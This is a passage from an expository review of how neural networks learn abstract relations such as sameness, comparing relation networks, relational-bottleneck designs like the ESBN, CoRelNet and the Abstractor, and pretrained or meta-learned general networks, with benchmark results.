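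Santoro and colleagues argue that sharing one function across all pairs discourages this kind of memorisation, because the function cannot easily specialise in the features of any one pair. This is plausible when training includes many different objects, but with a dozen or fewer, a lookup table is small enough for g to learn.

Battaglia and colleagues also acknowledge that graph networks of this kind cannot distinguish between certain different graphs, and that recursion and conditional loops are awkward to express as graphs. They ask where the graph should come from when the input is an image. In 2018 they knew of no single method that reliably extracted separate objects from raw sensory data.

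### Evidence from visual questions

The best-known result for the relation network is on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated images of simple solid objects, paired with questions about them. A typical question is whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. Santoro and colleagues trained the network on 70,000 scenes and about 700,000 questions.

A four-layer convolutional network reduced each image to a grid of roughly 8 by 8 cells, and the relation network treated each cell's vector, with its coordinates attached, as an object. There was no separate method for finding objects, so a cell could contain a whole object, part of one, or only background. The grid gave about 64 "objects" and 4,096 ordered pairs. A recurrent network turned the question into a vector, and g received this vector along with each pair because the question determines which relations matter.

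The table gives the percentage of correct answers. When CLEVR came out, the stacked-attention network was the best of the networks trained only on images and questions. Santoro and colleagues also retrained it with better settings.

| | All questions | Comparing attributes | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 96.0 | 86.7 |
| Most likely answer for the type of question | 41.8 | 51.3 | 34.6 |
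| Stacked attention, original result | 68.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Stacked attention, after retraining | 76.6 | 75.4 | 64.4 |
| Relation network | 95.5 | 97.1 | 90.1 |

The retrained network is the fairer comparison, and against it the relation network's lead shrinks from 27 points to about 19. The lead is larger on comparing attributes (about 22 points) and counting (about 26), which depend heavily on relations. The relation network scored 96.4% when given a list of each object's exact properties instead of an image, so having to extract objects from pixels lowered its accuracy only slightly on these images.

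Santoro and colleagues also built a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, to separate relational questions from other questions. Each image contains six objects, each a different colour and either a square or a circle. "What shape is the grey object?" is non-relational, and "What shape is the object farthest from the grey one?" is relational. The relation network scored above 94% on both types. When it was replaced with an MLP that had more parameters, the system also scored above 94% on non-relational questions but only 63% on relational ones. On questions about the nearest or farthest object, it scored 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two shapes.

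The same module worked on other kinds of input. In simulations of ten moving balls, some joined by invisible springs, it identified every connection correctly in 93% of test scenes, while an MLP of similar size did no better than chance. It also passed 18 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short text problems, using sentences as its objects. One existing memory network had passed 19.

These results show that sharing g makes relations much easier to learn. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar objects, because the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. Stabinger and colleagues point out that CLEVR has only 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour. That makes at most 9,216 ordered pairs of appearances, few enough for 70,000 scenes to cover well.

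High scores on CLEVR do not require a pairwise function either. *Systematic Generalization* (2018) lists the relation network among general designs that had often matched networks assembled for each question. Another is FiLM, which uses the question to rescale the features inside an otherwise ordinary convolutional network. By 2020, reported accuracies for the leading designs ranged from 97% to 99%.

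### Other numbers of objects and altered environments

The best out-of-distribution evidence for this view comes from several studies, reviewed by Battaglia and colleagues, that changed the number of entities between training and testing. In one from 2016, a graph network that learned to predict a physical system one step ahead could then simulate thousands of steps, and it remained accurate on systems with twice or half as many entities as in training. Later models transferred to simulated bodies with new numbers of joints, and networks that chose actions could handle new numbers of objects.

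The argument about familiar parts predicts this kind of generalisation. A system with twice as many balls contains more pairs, but each pair can follow the same physical law and resemble pairs from training. These tests do not measure generalisation to unfamiliar entities.

Santoro and colleagues tried a larger change by testing their relation network on a new type of system. After training on the simulated balls, the network predicted which body joints were connected in motion-capture recordings of a person walking. They illustrated this result with videos but gave no accuracy figure, so it is weaker evidence than the tests on size.

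*Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. It treats the squares of a game board as nodes and uses rules to label the edges between them, such as "left of", "directly above" or "in the same row or column". Each label has its own weights, which the network reuses wherever the label occurs. With only the eight labels for neighbouring squares, the network is practically equivalent to a convolutional layer with a three-by-three filter. Adding labels for distant squares lets information cross the board in one step, whereas the convolutional filter would need many layers.

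In one of Jiang and colleagues' games, the player must reach a goal without falling into rivers of lava. They trained on maps with two rivers and tested on maps with one or three. They also designed maps where the only way across is a portal to a random place on the other side. Across their games, they report that the graph-based player generalised better than convolutional networks and a logic-based network, both within and outside the training distribution. The tests changed the layout and rules of movement, but did not require the player to recognise a relation among new kinds of object.

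Jiang and colleagues also describe NerveNet, a graph network that controls simulated snakes and centipedes and has one node for each movable body part. It generalised better than MLPs when its designers changed the size of the body or disabled parts of it. They report that Amorpheus, a transformer that receives no information about how the parts connect, later outperformed NerveNet. A transformer still applies shared functions to every pair of parts, so this result supports sharing functions but casts doubt on the value of specifying the edges by hand.

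### Unseen combinations of colour and shape

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested whether a relation network could learn sameness in a way that generalised to a new object. They objected to Sort-of-CLEVR as evidence because it contains only twelve different objects (two shapes in six colours), its images are small, and it has no questions about whether two objects are the same in every respect.

They therefore made twelve versions of the dataset, each with one combination of colour and shape missing. Every image showed two objects, which matched in both colour and shape half the time. In one version, the training images included cyan circles and green squares but no cyan squares, and the test images included a cyan square. This is a mild test of generalisation, since the colour and the shape had both appeared in training and only their combination was new.

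The relation network passed 80% accuracy on the training images within 50,000 examples and eventually reached about 90%. On images with the missing combination, its average accuracy stayed at chance, even after hundreds of thousands of examples. Eleven objects make 11 matching pairs and 55 non-matching ones, so a lookup table of 66 entries would fit the training data. g may have learned something like that table, which would explain the result, but Kim and colleagues did not examine g itself.

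Another possible cause is that the network's "objects" were cells in a grid, each covering a large, overlapping region of the image. Kim and colleagues also trained the relation network on their random black-and-white patterns, and it did worse on larger images, much as ordinary convolutional networks had. At 180 by 180 pixels it never learned the task, whereas the system that received the two patterns separately learned within 5 million examples at every image size.

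This suggests that the grid cells cause some of the problem. It does not explain why the relation network failed on the cyan square, because Kim and colleagues tested the separated system only on the random patterns. Puebla and Bowers later found that networks with separated objects still performed poorly on some new drawing styles, which suggests that separation alone is not enough. Webb, Sinha and Cohen later ran a cleaner test with held-out characters, giving the relation network one vector for each object.

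One of the two main replies from defenders of neural networks is that critics drew too broad a conclusion. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* notes that others cited Kim and colleagues' work as evidence that feed-forward networks in general could not learn sameness. Adam Santoro made a similar point about convolutional networks in Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* (2021): "Absence of evidence is not necessarily evidence of absence." He added that neural networks can in principle approximate any function, and that researchers have to find the conditions under which a network learns the one they want.

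The objection concerns what training produces, so the appeal to approximation, which concerns what a network can represent, does not answer it. Santoro's point about conditions has held up better. Since then, Gupta and colleagues have trained small convolutional networks to generalise sameness, and *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* reports nearly 100% accuracy on new kinds of images under certain conditions. That result came from vision transformers with CLIP pretraining, which matches images with captions. These networks apply shared functions to every pair of image patches, but pretraining also contributed, so their success cannot clearly be attributed to sharing alone.

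The other reply is that relation networks did fail, but because the encoder gave them inputs that were not really objects. *SpatialSim*, a 2022 study of graph networks that recognise arrangements of objects, cites both Kim and colleagues and Puebla and Bowers. It follows Puebla and Bowers's suggestion that a network needs representations of objects and their relations, and works in that setting. On this view, graph networks can still be used for reasoning, but the encoder still has to solve much of the original problem.

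### The case for graphs in 2025

Researchers who favour explicit graphs now tend to add them to large general networks. In *Why Relational Graphs Will Save the Next Generation of Vision Foundation Models?*, Ziaeetabar (2025) proposes that a large pretrained vision model should supply the nodes, such as hands, tools and body parts, and a smaller module should infer the edges for each input. In a video of someone holding a jar in the left hand and steadying it with the right, the left hand's edge to the jar would carry more weight than the right hand's. A fixed graph based on the skeleton would treat both hands alike.

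Ziaeetabar reports accuracy on four sets of videos of people handling objects. On one, EPIC-KITCHENS, a general model without a graph scored 66.3%, a model with a fixed graph 67.5%, and a model with an inferred graph 69.8%. Across all four sets, the model with the inferred graph beat the one with the fixed graph by 1.7 to 2.6 points and the general model by 3.1 to 3.9. Some of the gap with the general model may come from a change of underlying model, because the table lists ActionCLIP as the baseline without a graph, while the text describes VideoMAE as the basis of every version.

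The inferred graph also reduced processing time from 45 to 41 milliseconds per clip. In principle, such a graph saves computation by leaving out irrelevant pairs, though Ziaeetabar concedes that many current versions still compute the full table of relations.

These gains in action recognition are modest. Ziaeetabar also claims better out-of-distribution robustness, but the accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of any particular change between training and testing. Part of the motivation is the claim that vision transformers often fail even at same-different judgements, but the near-perfect results with CLIP pretraining show that this is not true of vision transformers in general.

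## Second view: let only relations reach the reasoning stage

A relation network applies the same function to every pair of objects, but that function receives both embeddings in full and can pass on anything in them. Webb and colleagues see this as the network's main weakness. They want the network to discard the objects' own features before the reasoning stage. If that stage receives only the information that the outer two pictures match and the middle one differs, it cannot learn a rule that depends on the pictures showing cats.

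Transformers also pass on object features and use relations only to weight them. In *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) argue that the resulting vectors mix relations with features, and that transformers therefore need more examples to learn a relation.

The case for the bottleneck is mainly about how much data a network needs. None of these researchers claims that general networks cannot learn relations, and Webb and colleagues accept that large language models solve various analogy problems as well as college students do. But those models train on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, while children typically learn relational tasks from fewer than about 20 examples.

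### What makes a task purely relational

Webb and colleagues define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to later reasoning. Their formal version starts with a set of objects x₁ to x_N and a target Y, which is the right answer. A relational signal is the collection of relations between all pairs of different objects:

R = { r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for all i ≠ j }

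A task is purely relational if some such R is sufficient for predicting Y, without further information about the objects. "Does this row follow the pattern ABA?" is purely relational, because three same-or-different comparisons answer it. "Does this row follow the pattern ABA and show only animals?" also depends on what the objects are. Altabaa and colleagues call such tasks partially relational, and include mathematics problems and natural language among them.

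The name comes from information bottleneck theory, which describes the best way to compress an input X into a representation Z that still predicts Y. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. The best Z minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term penalises information that Z retains about the input, and the second rewards information that Z retains about the answer. The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

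In the balanced same/different task with 100 characters, the answer contains one bit of information. A representation that stores both characters holds about 11 bits, while one that stores only "same" or "different" holds one bit and predicts the answer equally well. A network can use the other ten or so bits to learn rules about particular characters.

Finding the best Z directly is very hard when the inputs are images, so Webb and colleagues propose building the compression into the network by allowing only relational signals as candidates for Z. If the task is purely relational, this smaller set is certain to contain a sufficient representation, and it excludes many that carry irrelevant detail. The formula explains the design of the networks they review, but those networks do not compute it during training or use it when they run.

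Under this definition, how much is filtered out depends on the function r. If r could be any function of two objects, it could return the first one, and nothing would be filtered out. The pairwise function of a relation network would then qualify too. In practice, the filtering comes from the inner product, which all three main designs use to compare embeddings.

### The ESBN and its two-column memory

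The earliest of these designs, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), draws on an old distinction in cognitive science between roles and fillers. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, illustrate it with the sentence "I am a human", where "I" fills the role of subject. In the row cat, dog, cat, the roles might be "first picture", "second picture" and "third picture". The ESBN learns its roles, whereas in earlier models the modeller usually wrote them in by hand.

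In the main version, by Webb, Sinha and Cohen, the network has an encoder, a controller and a memory. The controller is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network with gates that regulate what it retains from one step to the next. The memory is a table with two columns. One column holds labels that the controller produces, each a list of 256 numbers, and the other holds image embeddings. (Webb, Sinha and Cohen call the labels "keys". The later review calls them "values", to match the usage in attention.)

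The images arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into an embedding.
2. The controller produces a new label, using only its own previous state and whatever it last retrieved from memory.
3. The network takes the inner product of the new embedding with every embedding already in the table.
4. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the weighted average of the stored labels goes to the controller for its next step.
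5. The new label and the new embedding become a new row of the table.

The model uses the embedding only to find earlier images that resemble the current one. The controller receives the labels stored beside those images and never the embedding itself. Programmers call this indirection, and pointers work similarly.

| Image | Match in memory | What the controller retrieves | New row in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
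| Cat | None | Zeros | Label 1, cat |
| Dog | Cat (weak) | Label 1, low confidence | Label 2, dog |
| Cat | Cat (strong), dog (weak) | Mostly label 1, high confidence | Label 3, cat |

For plane, car, plane, the third column would be much the same, so the controller can treat the two rows alike.

The confidence value is needed because softmax gives the only row in a one-row table a weight of 1, however poor the match. The controller would therefore retrieve label 1 for both a dog and a second cat. To distinguish these cases, the network also maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 and sends the result along with the label. A retrieved label reaches the controller one step late, so the network gets an extra step after the last image before it answers.

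Webb, Sinha and Cohen examined the labels in a network trained on distribution-of-three with only five characters. The labels for the first three images formed three tight clusters, and the clusters for held-out characters lay almost exactly on top of those for training characters. They therefore describe the labels as symbol-like. Part of this result follows from the design, because the controller has retrieved only zeros when it produces its first two labels, so each of those labels must be the same in every problem. It is more telling that when a held-out character appeared a second time, the network retrieved the right label for it, even though the encoder had never trained on that character.

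### CoRelNet and the relation matrix

Kerg and colleagues suspected in 2022 that most of the ESBN's components were unnecessary. Their Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet) has no memory or controller. It encodes all the objects, takes the inner product of every pair, and applies softmax to each row of the resulting relation matrix. It then concatenates the rows and feeds them to an MLP, called the decoder, which outputs the answer. In the identity rules task, the five pictures and four choices make nine objects, so the decoder receives only the 81 numbers in the relation matrix.

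When the ESBN compares a new image with its memory, it computes part of one row of this matrix, whereas CoRelNet computes all the rows at once. This makes CoRelNet easier to train, because the error signal does not have to travel back through a long series of steps, which would weaken it.

A small example shows why the matrix helps with held-out objects. Let embeddings have two components, with A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The inner product of A with itself is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and that of A with B is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Before the softmax, the row ABA gives this matrix:

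| | A | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Now take two held-out objects, C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (0.8, −0.6):

C · C = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1

D · D = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1

C · D = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0

The row CDC therefore gives the same matrix as ABA. Because the decoder receives the same input for both rows, it must give the same answer, whatever rule it has learned. A lookup table prevented generalisation in the two-character example, but it doesn't here, because a table of matrix patterns still applies to new objects.

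The match is only approximate when two different objects have similar embeddings. Suppose that the pair is A = (1, 0) and E = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, but their inner product is 0.8, and the row AEA gives this matrix:

| | A | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **E** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **A** | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

For the pattern AAA, every entry is 1. The matrix for AEA is closer to this matrix than to the one for ABA, so a decoder trained only on zeros and ones may well classify AEA as AAA. The softmax does not fix this at such a small scale. It turns the top row for AEA into about 0.35, 0.29, 0.35, compared with 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 for ABA and 0.33 throughout for AAA.

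Longer embeddings would help, because if every component were ten times larger, every score would be a hundred times larger, and the softmax would give about 0.5, 0, 0.5 for both ABA and AEA. Training can lengthen the embeddings, and context normalisation, which rescales them within each problem, also separates the embeddings of similar objects.

Kerg and colleagues say that the inner product always scores identical objects higher than different ones, but this fails when embeddings differ in length. For example, the vector (1, 0) scores 1 with itself and 3 with (3, 0). The method depends on an encoder that produces embeddings of roughly equal length and keeps those of different objects well apart, even for objects absent from its training data.

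### The Abstractor and its learned symbols

The Abstractor brings the bottleneck into the transformer. It computes queries, keys and attention weights from the objects in the usual way but changes what the weights act on. In place of values computed from the objects, it averages symbols, which are learned vectors that do not depend on the objects' features. Altabaa and colleagues call this relational cross-attention:

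new vector for item i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

In the simplest version, the first position has the symbol s₁ in every problem, the second has s₂, and so on. In the earlier example of cat, dog, cat, the third item's attention weights were 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. An Abstractor therefore gives that item the vector 0.47 s₁ + 0.06 s₂ + 0.47 s₃, which shows that it matches positions 1 and 3. The row plane, car, plane produces the same vector if the weights are the same. Altabaa and colleagues compare the symbols to the x in y = x², which stands for a number without specifying which one.

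Position does not always identify an object well. In a sentence, the subject can be the second word or the fifth. Symbols can instead depend on the distance between two items, or the network can use each object's features to choose from a learned library of symbols. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that the second option weakens the bottleneck, because features then influence which symbol an object gets.

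The Abstractor can also represent more kinds of relation than the original ESBN and CoRelNet. Its queries and keys come from separate learned maps, so "A before B" can score differently from "B before A". It has several heads, and each can compare the objects by a different attribute, such as colour or shape.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the first of these abilities with 64 random vectors in a fixed order. Each network received two of the vectors and had to predict which came first. It trained on half of the 4,096 possible pairs and was tested on other pairs of the same vectors. The Abstractor learned the order, and so did a version of CoRelNet with separate maps for the two sides. Standard CoRelNet and a plain MLP did not learn it at all.

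They tested the second ability with the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if, on each of four attributes, they are all alike or all different. The Abstractor clearly outperformed CoRelNet, which stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples it received. Removing CoRelNet's softmax helped somewhat. Softmax expresses each score relative to the others in its row, which can hide whether two cards match.

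### Features that can still get through

Separate maps for queries and keys make the bottleneck less strict. Altabaa and colleagues prove that an Abstractor layer with suitable encoders can approximate any continuous function of an object's relations to the others, where a relation can be any continuous function of two objects. This includes relations that ignore the second object, such as "the first object is a cat". An inner product can represent this relation if the query encoder outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the key encoder always outputs 1. The design allows this, although the network is probably less likely to learn it than if features were available directly.

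CoRelNet uses the same encoder on both sides, which prevents this trick. But the diagonal of its matrix holds each embedding's inner product with itself, which is its squared length. If training makes the embeddings of cats longer than those of dogs, the decoder can use the diagonal to locate the cats. The formal definition of a relational signal excludes these self-comparisons. They may sometimes be useful, for example in the "left-of" game, where CoRelNet learned to identify the darker of two objects even though its comparison is symmetric.

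All three designs therefore reduce the information about individual objects that reaches the later stages, but none removes it completely. Experiments are needed to determine how well they generalise.

### Two or five characters in training, the rest in the test

The main ESBN experiment, from 2020, used the four standard tasks with 100 Unicode characters. Webb, Sinha and Cohen compared the ESBN with six other networks, all with the same type of encoder, and trained each network ten times in every setting. They applied context normalisation in all but one case because it helped almost every network.

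When no characters were held out, the networks trained on 10,000 problems, or 18,810 in the same/different task. Holding out 95 characters leaves only five for training, which limits the number of different problems. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, on 10,000 test problems made only from held-out characters. The Neural Turing Machine is an earlier network with an external memory.

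| Task | Training characters | Training problems | Chance | ESBN | Transformer | Relation network | Neural Turing Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 5 | 40 | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 66.7 |
| Same/different | 2 | 4 | 50 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 53.3 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 5 | 480 | 50 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Distribution-of-three | 5 | 360 | 25 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 34.0 |
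| Identity rules | 5 | 8,640 | 25 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 | 64.9 |

The ESBN also learned much faster. On the three harder tasks, it reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 weight updates, while the others needed thousands or tens of thousands.

The transformer provides the clearest contrast, because it learned to solve these problems in a way that depended on the characters. On identity rules it scored 98.3% when the test used familiar characters and 67.1% when 95 characters were held out of training. On distribution-of-three it fell from 88.7% to 32.1%, well below the 50% that elimination alone would give.

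Unfamiliar objects were not the main reason the relation network scored low on the same two tasks. Even with no characters held out, it scored only 41.5% on identity rules and 35.6% on distribution-of-three. Webb, Sinha and Cohen suggest that both tasks depend on relations among three objects, which a relation network has to build from pairs. With 100,000 training problems and familiar characters, the network reached about 89% and 85%.

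The same/different task needs only one comparison. After training on five characters and 40 problems, the relation network and the transformer both judged 95 new characters almost perfectly. This counts against the strongest form of the argument for the bottleneck, since both networks can pass on object features but evidently did not rely on them. They failed only when trained on two characters, and the large variation in their scores suggests that even then they did not fail in every run.

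Like the ESBN, the Neural Turing Machine has a memory that it searches by similarity, but its controller receives the embeddings directly. It scored close to the transformer on the three harder tasks, so a memory is not enough by itself. Webb and colleagues conclude that the ESBN succeeds because it keeps the embeddings separate from the controller.

The test conditions suited the ESBN because all four tasks are purely relational and each character had only one image. Two copies of a held-out character therefore always received identical embeddings, whereas two different photographs of the same cat would not. The ESBN learned "same" from four examples, but it went through those same four problems 100 times.

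Sinha and colleagues had found that an earlier version of the network, which could also draw the missing picture, could not draw held-out characters when all its parts were trained together from scratch. Presumably the decoder had never learned how. The network still chose the right answer from a list, even with 95 characters held out. With an encoder and decoder pre-trained on all 100 characters, it solved distribution-of-three almost perfectly after training on only 36 problems with three characters, but in that case the encoder had already seen the held-out characters.

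### Patterns missing from training

Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet generalised better than the ESBN, so neither the memory nor the recurrent controller was essential. They then withheld relations as well as objects from training. In one test, the rows had four objects instead of three. The training rows contained at most two different objects, as in ABAB, and every test row contained exactly three, as in ABCA. CoRelNet was close to perfect on this test and on match-to-sample with unseen triplet patterns.

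Its accuracy dropped when Kerg and colleagues removed both ABAA and ABAB from the training patterns, but not when they removed only one. They suggest that the network builds new patterns out of basic ones, and that training has to include enough of those basic patterns. New objects can produce the same relation matrix as familiar ones, but a new pattern produces a matrix that the decoder has never received. The decoder is an ordinary MLP, so how well it handles such a matrix depends on the training data.

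### Sorting with fewer examples

The best-known result for the Abstractor, from 2023, is on sorting. Altabaa and colleagues made 48 objects by pairing each of 4 random vectors with each of 12 others. Each set of vectors had its own fixed order, and objects were sorted by their first vector, with ties broken by the second. The network received ten objects in random order and had to output their positions in sorted order.

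They trained each network on between 100 and 3,000 sequences, with ten runs at each size. The Abstractor needed far fewer sequences than a transformer, although it had fewer trainable parameters (about 387,000 against 470,000). They also built a control network that was identical to the Abstractor but used ordinary cross-attention instead of relational cross-attention. The control also needed far more data than the Abstractor, which is stronger evidence that the advantage comes from the symbols than the comparison with the transformer is.

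Altabaa and colleagues first trained both networks on a similar task, using 3,000 sequences with the order of the 4 vectors shuffled, and then on the original order. This pre-training helped the Abstractor learn the original order much faster but didn't help the transformer.

These tests used new sequences of the same 48 objects, so they show that the Abstractor learns from less data, but not that it can sort held-out objects. A further experiment comes closer to testing that. Altabaa and colleagues trained both networks on 3,000 sequences, enough for each to learn the task, then distorted all the objects with the same random linear map. The Abstractor's accuracy held up better than the transformer's. They point out that such maps roughly preserve inner products when vectors have many components. That explanation is incomplete, because the objects had only 12 components. The Abstractor also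 applies its own learned maps before it takes inner products, and a random distortion does not generally preserve the inner products that result.

### Counting in children and in networks

Webb and colleagues also present the bottleneck as a possible account of how people acquire abstract concepts. Their main example is counting. Young children can recite number words before they can use them. When asked for a certain number of objects, a child at first succeeds only with one, later with two, and so on. At around five, many children quickly master the larger numbers. Psychologists disagree about what this jump means. According to Webb and colleagues, the ESBN is the only network tested that shows a similar jump, because it learns a procedure that doesn't depend on particular numbers.

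The experiment comes from Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*. Each network had to pick a requested number of objects from a row of 40 places, learning from rewards alone. A separate module had already learned to recite the numbers up to 15, and the requests in training went up to 10. Dulberg and colleagues trained 30 copies of each network and recorded when each copy first passed 66% accuracy on each number.

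All 30 ESBNs met the criterion for every number from 1 to 10, compared with 25 of the LSTMs and only 3 of the transformers. The ESBN's progress fitted an S-shaped curve with its turning point at about 4.4 on average, close to where children's learning speeds up. The ESBN also had considerable success with requests for 11 to 15 objects, which the LSTM and the transformer could not handle. These requests were new, although the reciting module had already learned the numbers.

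Two details weaken the link to the relational bottleneck. First, this version of the ESBN had no strict bottleneck, because its controller received the current number directly as well as through the memory. Dulberg and colleagues conclude that strict separation may be unnecessary. Second, they tested a simpler network whose controller received the row of objects and a single score for the similarity between the current count and the requested number. It learned the task even better and also worked on larger numbers, but showed no jump. Comparing numbers by similarity was therefore enough for good counting. The resemblance to children depended on something else, which Dulberg and colleagues think may be the difficulty of learning to use the memory.

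### From a strict bottleneck to a parallel path

Many tasks need features as well as relations. For mathematics problems such as expanding polynomials, Altabaa and colleagues placed an Abstractor beside an ordinary path that carries the full input, so the decoder could use both. This network was more accurate than transformers of two sizes on all five problem types they tried.

More recent work on language takes the same approach. In the Dual Attention Transformer, some heads use ordinary attention and others use relational attention, which retrieves a symbol together with a set of comparison scores. Earlier evidence that this helps with language was limited to modest gains in predicting text. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) tested it more broadly in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, using BabyLM, a challenge that limits the training text to 10 or 100 million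 words.

When trained on 10 million words, the dual design outperformed matched standard transformers on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The largest gains were on structural features such as subject-verb agreement. In the 100-million-word track, the best dual model ranked sixth of 55 entries. Brasoveanu and colleagues also varied the share of relational heads in the smaller models and found that having some helped, but adding more brought no further improvement.

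## Third view: general networks learn relations from enough varied data

Supporters of the third view argue that a network needs no part designed for relations, such as an Abstractor, because a general network can learn abstract relations if its training data are varied enough. A network trained on two characters can solve the task with a lookup table. If it trains on thousands of objects drawn in many styles, the table becomes very large, and a shortcut such as "a cat in third place means ABA" produces errors that training can correct.

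Even varied data do not determine the answers for held-out objects, so the network still needs an inductive bias that favours the relation. On this view, earlier training can supply that bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretrained networks can have very different biases from networks trained from scratch. When several rules fit the data, training on related problems can change which one a network learns.

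Some researchers have contributed to both the second and third views. Taylor Webb, who led the work on the ESBN and the relational bottleneck, is also one of the five authors of *Whither symbols*. The disagreement is mainly about how much data a general network needs and what those data must contain.

### Squiggles, photographs and the relation "same"

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues provided strong early evidence for this view in 2023, in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They compared a 50-layer ResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and applies attention between them. Some networks started from random weights, while others had been pretrained, either to classify photographs or with CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

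All the networks then trained on images of two objects, either identical or different. There were four kinds of object: squiggles like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of real things. For each kind, the researchers used 1,200 objects to make 6,400 training images and kept 100 other objects for the test. Every test therefore used held-out objects, and most also used a kind of object missing from this stage of training.

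Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance on new squiggles, as in the older studies. The vision transformer with CLIP pretraining had these median accuracies over five runs, in per cent:

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
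| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Networks trained on squiggles generalised best, averaging 97.8% on the other three kinds of object. Networks trained on photographs scored perfectly on new photographs but performed at chance on squiggles, probably because two different photographed objects usually differ in colour and texture as well as shape, so a network can succeed by comparing colours. Squiggles differ only in outline, so a network trained on them has to compare shapes.

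Tartaglini and colleagues tested this explanation using the original coloured shapes, greyscale copies, and copies covered in plain grey. A vision transformer trained from scratch on the originals scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes, but only 66.2% on greyscale shapes and 62.6% on plain grey ones. When two objects shared a colour but differed in shape and texture, it answered "same" 86% of the time.

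CLIP pretraining weakened the preference for colour but did not remove it. After training on the coloured originals, the pretrained transformer still gave the label "same" to 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. After training on plain grey shapes, it made this mistake on 2% of such pairs, but it gave the label "same" to 47% of pairs that differed only in texture, which had never varied in its training images. The choice of training images therefore affected which differences led the network to label a pair "different".

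A lack of colour is not the whole explanation, because training on handwritten characters, which also have no colour or texture, gave only 55.3% on squiggles.

In the tests so far, "same" had meant identical pixels, so a network could succeed by matching small patches. The researchers therefore made 1,024 realistic images from 16 three-dimensional objects on a table, with rotation and lighting changing the pixels of each object. The transformers with CLIP pretraining reached median accuracies of 80% to 90% on these images without further training. No other combination of network and pretraining generalised to them consistently.

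These networks had been pretrained on far more than the 6,400 training images. Before any fine-tuning, a linear classifier using CLIP's embeddings could separate "same" from "different" with 80% to 100% accuracy, so much of the information about the relation was available after pretraining. The number or variety of CLIP's images may have helped, as may captions with phrases such as "two of". The experiment cannot separate these causes, and controlled comparisons of data and architecture address that question more directly.

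The success was also less reliable than the medians suggest, because one of the five runs of the transformer trained on squiggles did much worse than the others on new kinds of object. Tartaglini and colleagues add that infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples to generalise "same" and "different".

### Training a network to generalise

Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed that the training method can matter as much as the amount of data. Their small convolutional networks, which were not pretrained on photographs, learned the relation "same" in drawing styles on which Puebla and Bowers' much larger ResNets had struggled.

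The method, called model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly to many tasks. Let θ be the weights and Lₜ the network's error on task t. Ordinary training minimises

Σₜ Lₜ(θ)

while this form of meta-learning minimises

Σₜ Lₜ(θₜ), where θₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

The second formula measures the error after the network has taken a small training step on the task, where α sets the size of the step. In this study, each task was to judge sameness in one of ten drawing styles, such as irregular polygons or arrows.

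Training consisted of short episodes, each in a single style. In each episode, the network adjusted its weights on 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images and then classified three others. Its errors on those three determined how the starting weights changed, so a feature that distinguished only the first set of images was of little use.

Gupta and colleagues generated 1,000 episodes per style for meta-learning and pooled the same images into one set for ordinary training, so that only the method differed. With ordinary training, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly stayed at chance, even on new images in familiar styles. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect in all ten styles, but the two-layer network still failed on most of them.

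In the tests on withheld styles described earlier, the six-layer network scored about 95% or higher on every style except arrows, scrambled shapes and bent lines. It did worst on bent lines but still scored above chance, whereas large ResNets had failed on that style.

The comparison with those ResNets is not quite even, because test episodes apparently also begin with a few labelled images, so the network can adjust to the withheld style before it answers. Puebla and Bowers gave their ResNets no such practice. Gupta and colleagues' own comparison of the two training methods is therefore more informative, although it covers only familiar styles. It shows that networks of the same design, trained on the same images, can fail or succeed at sameness depending on the training objective.

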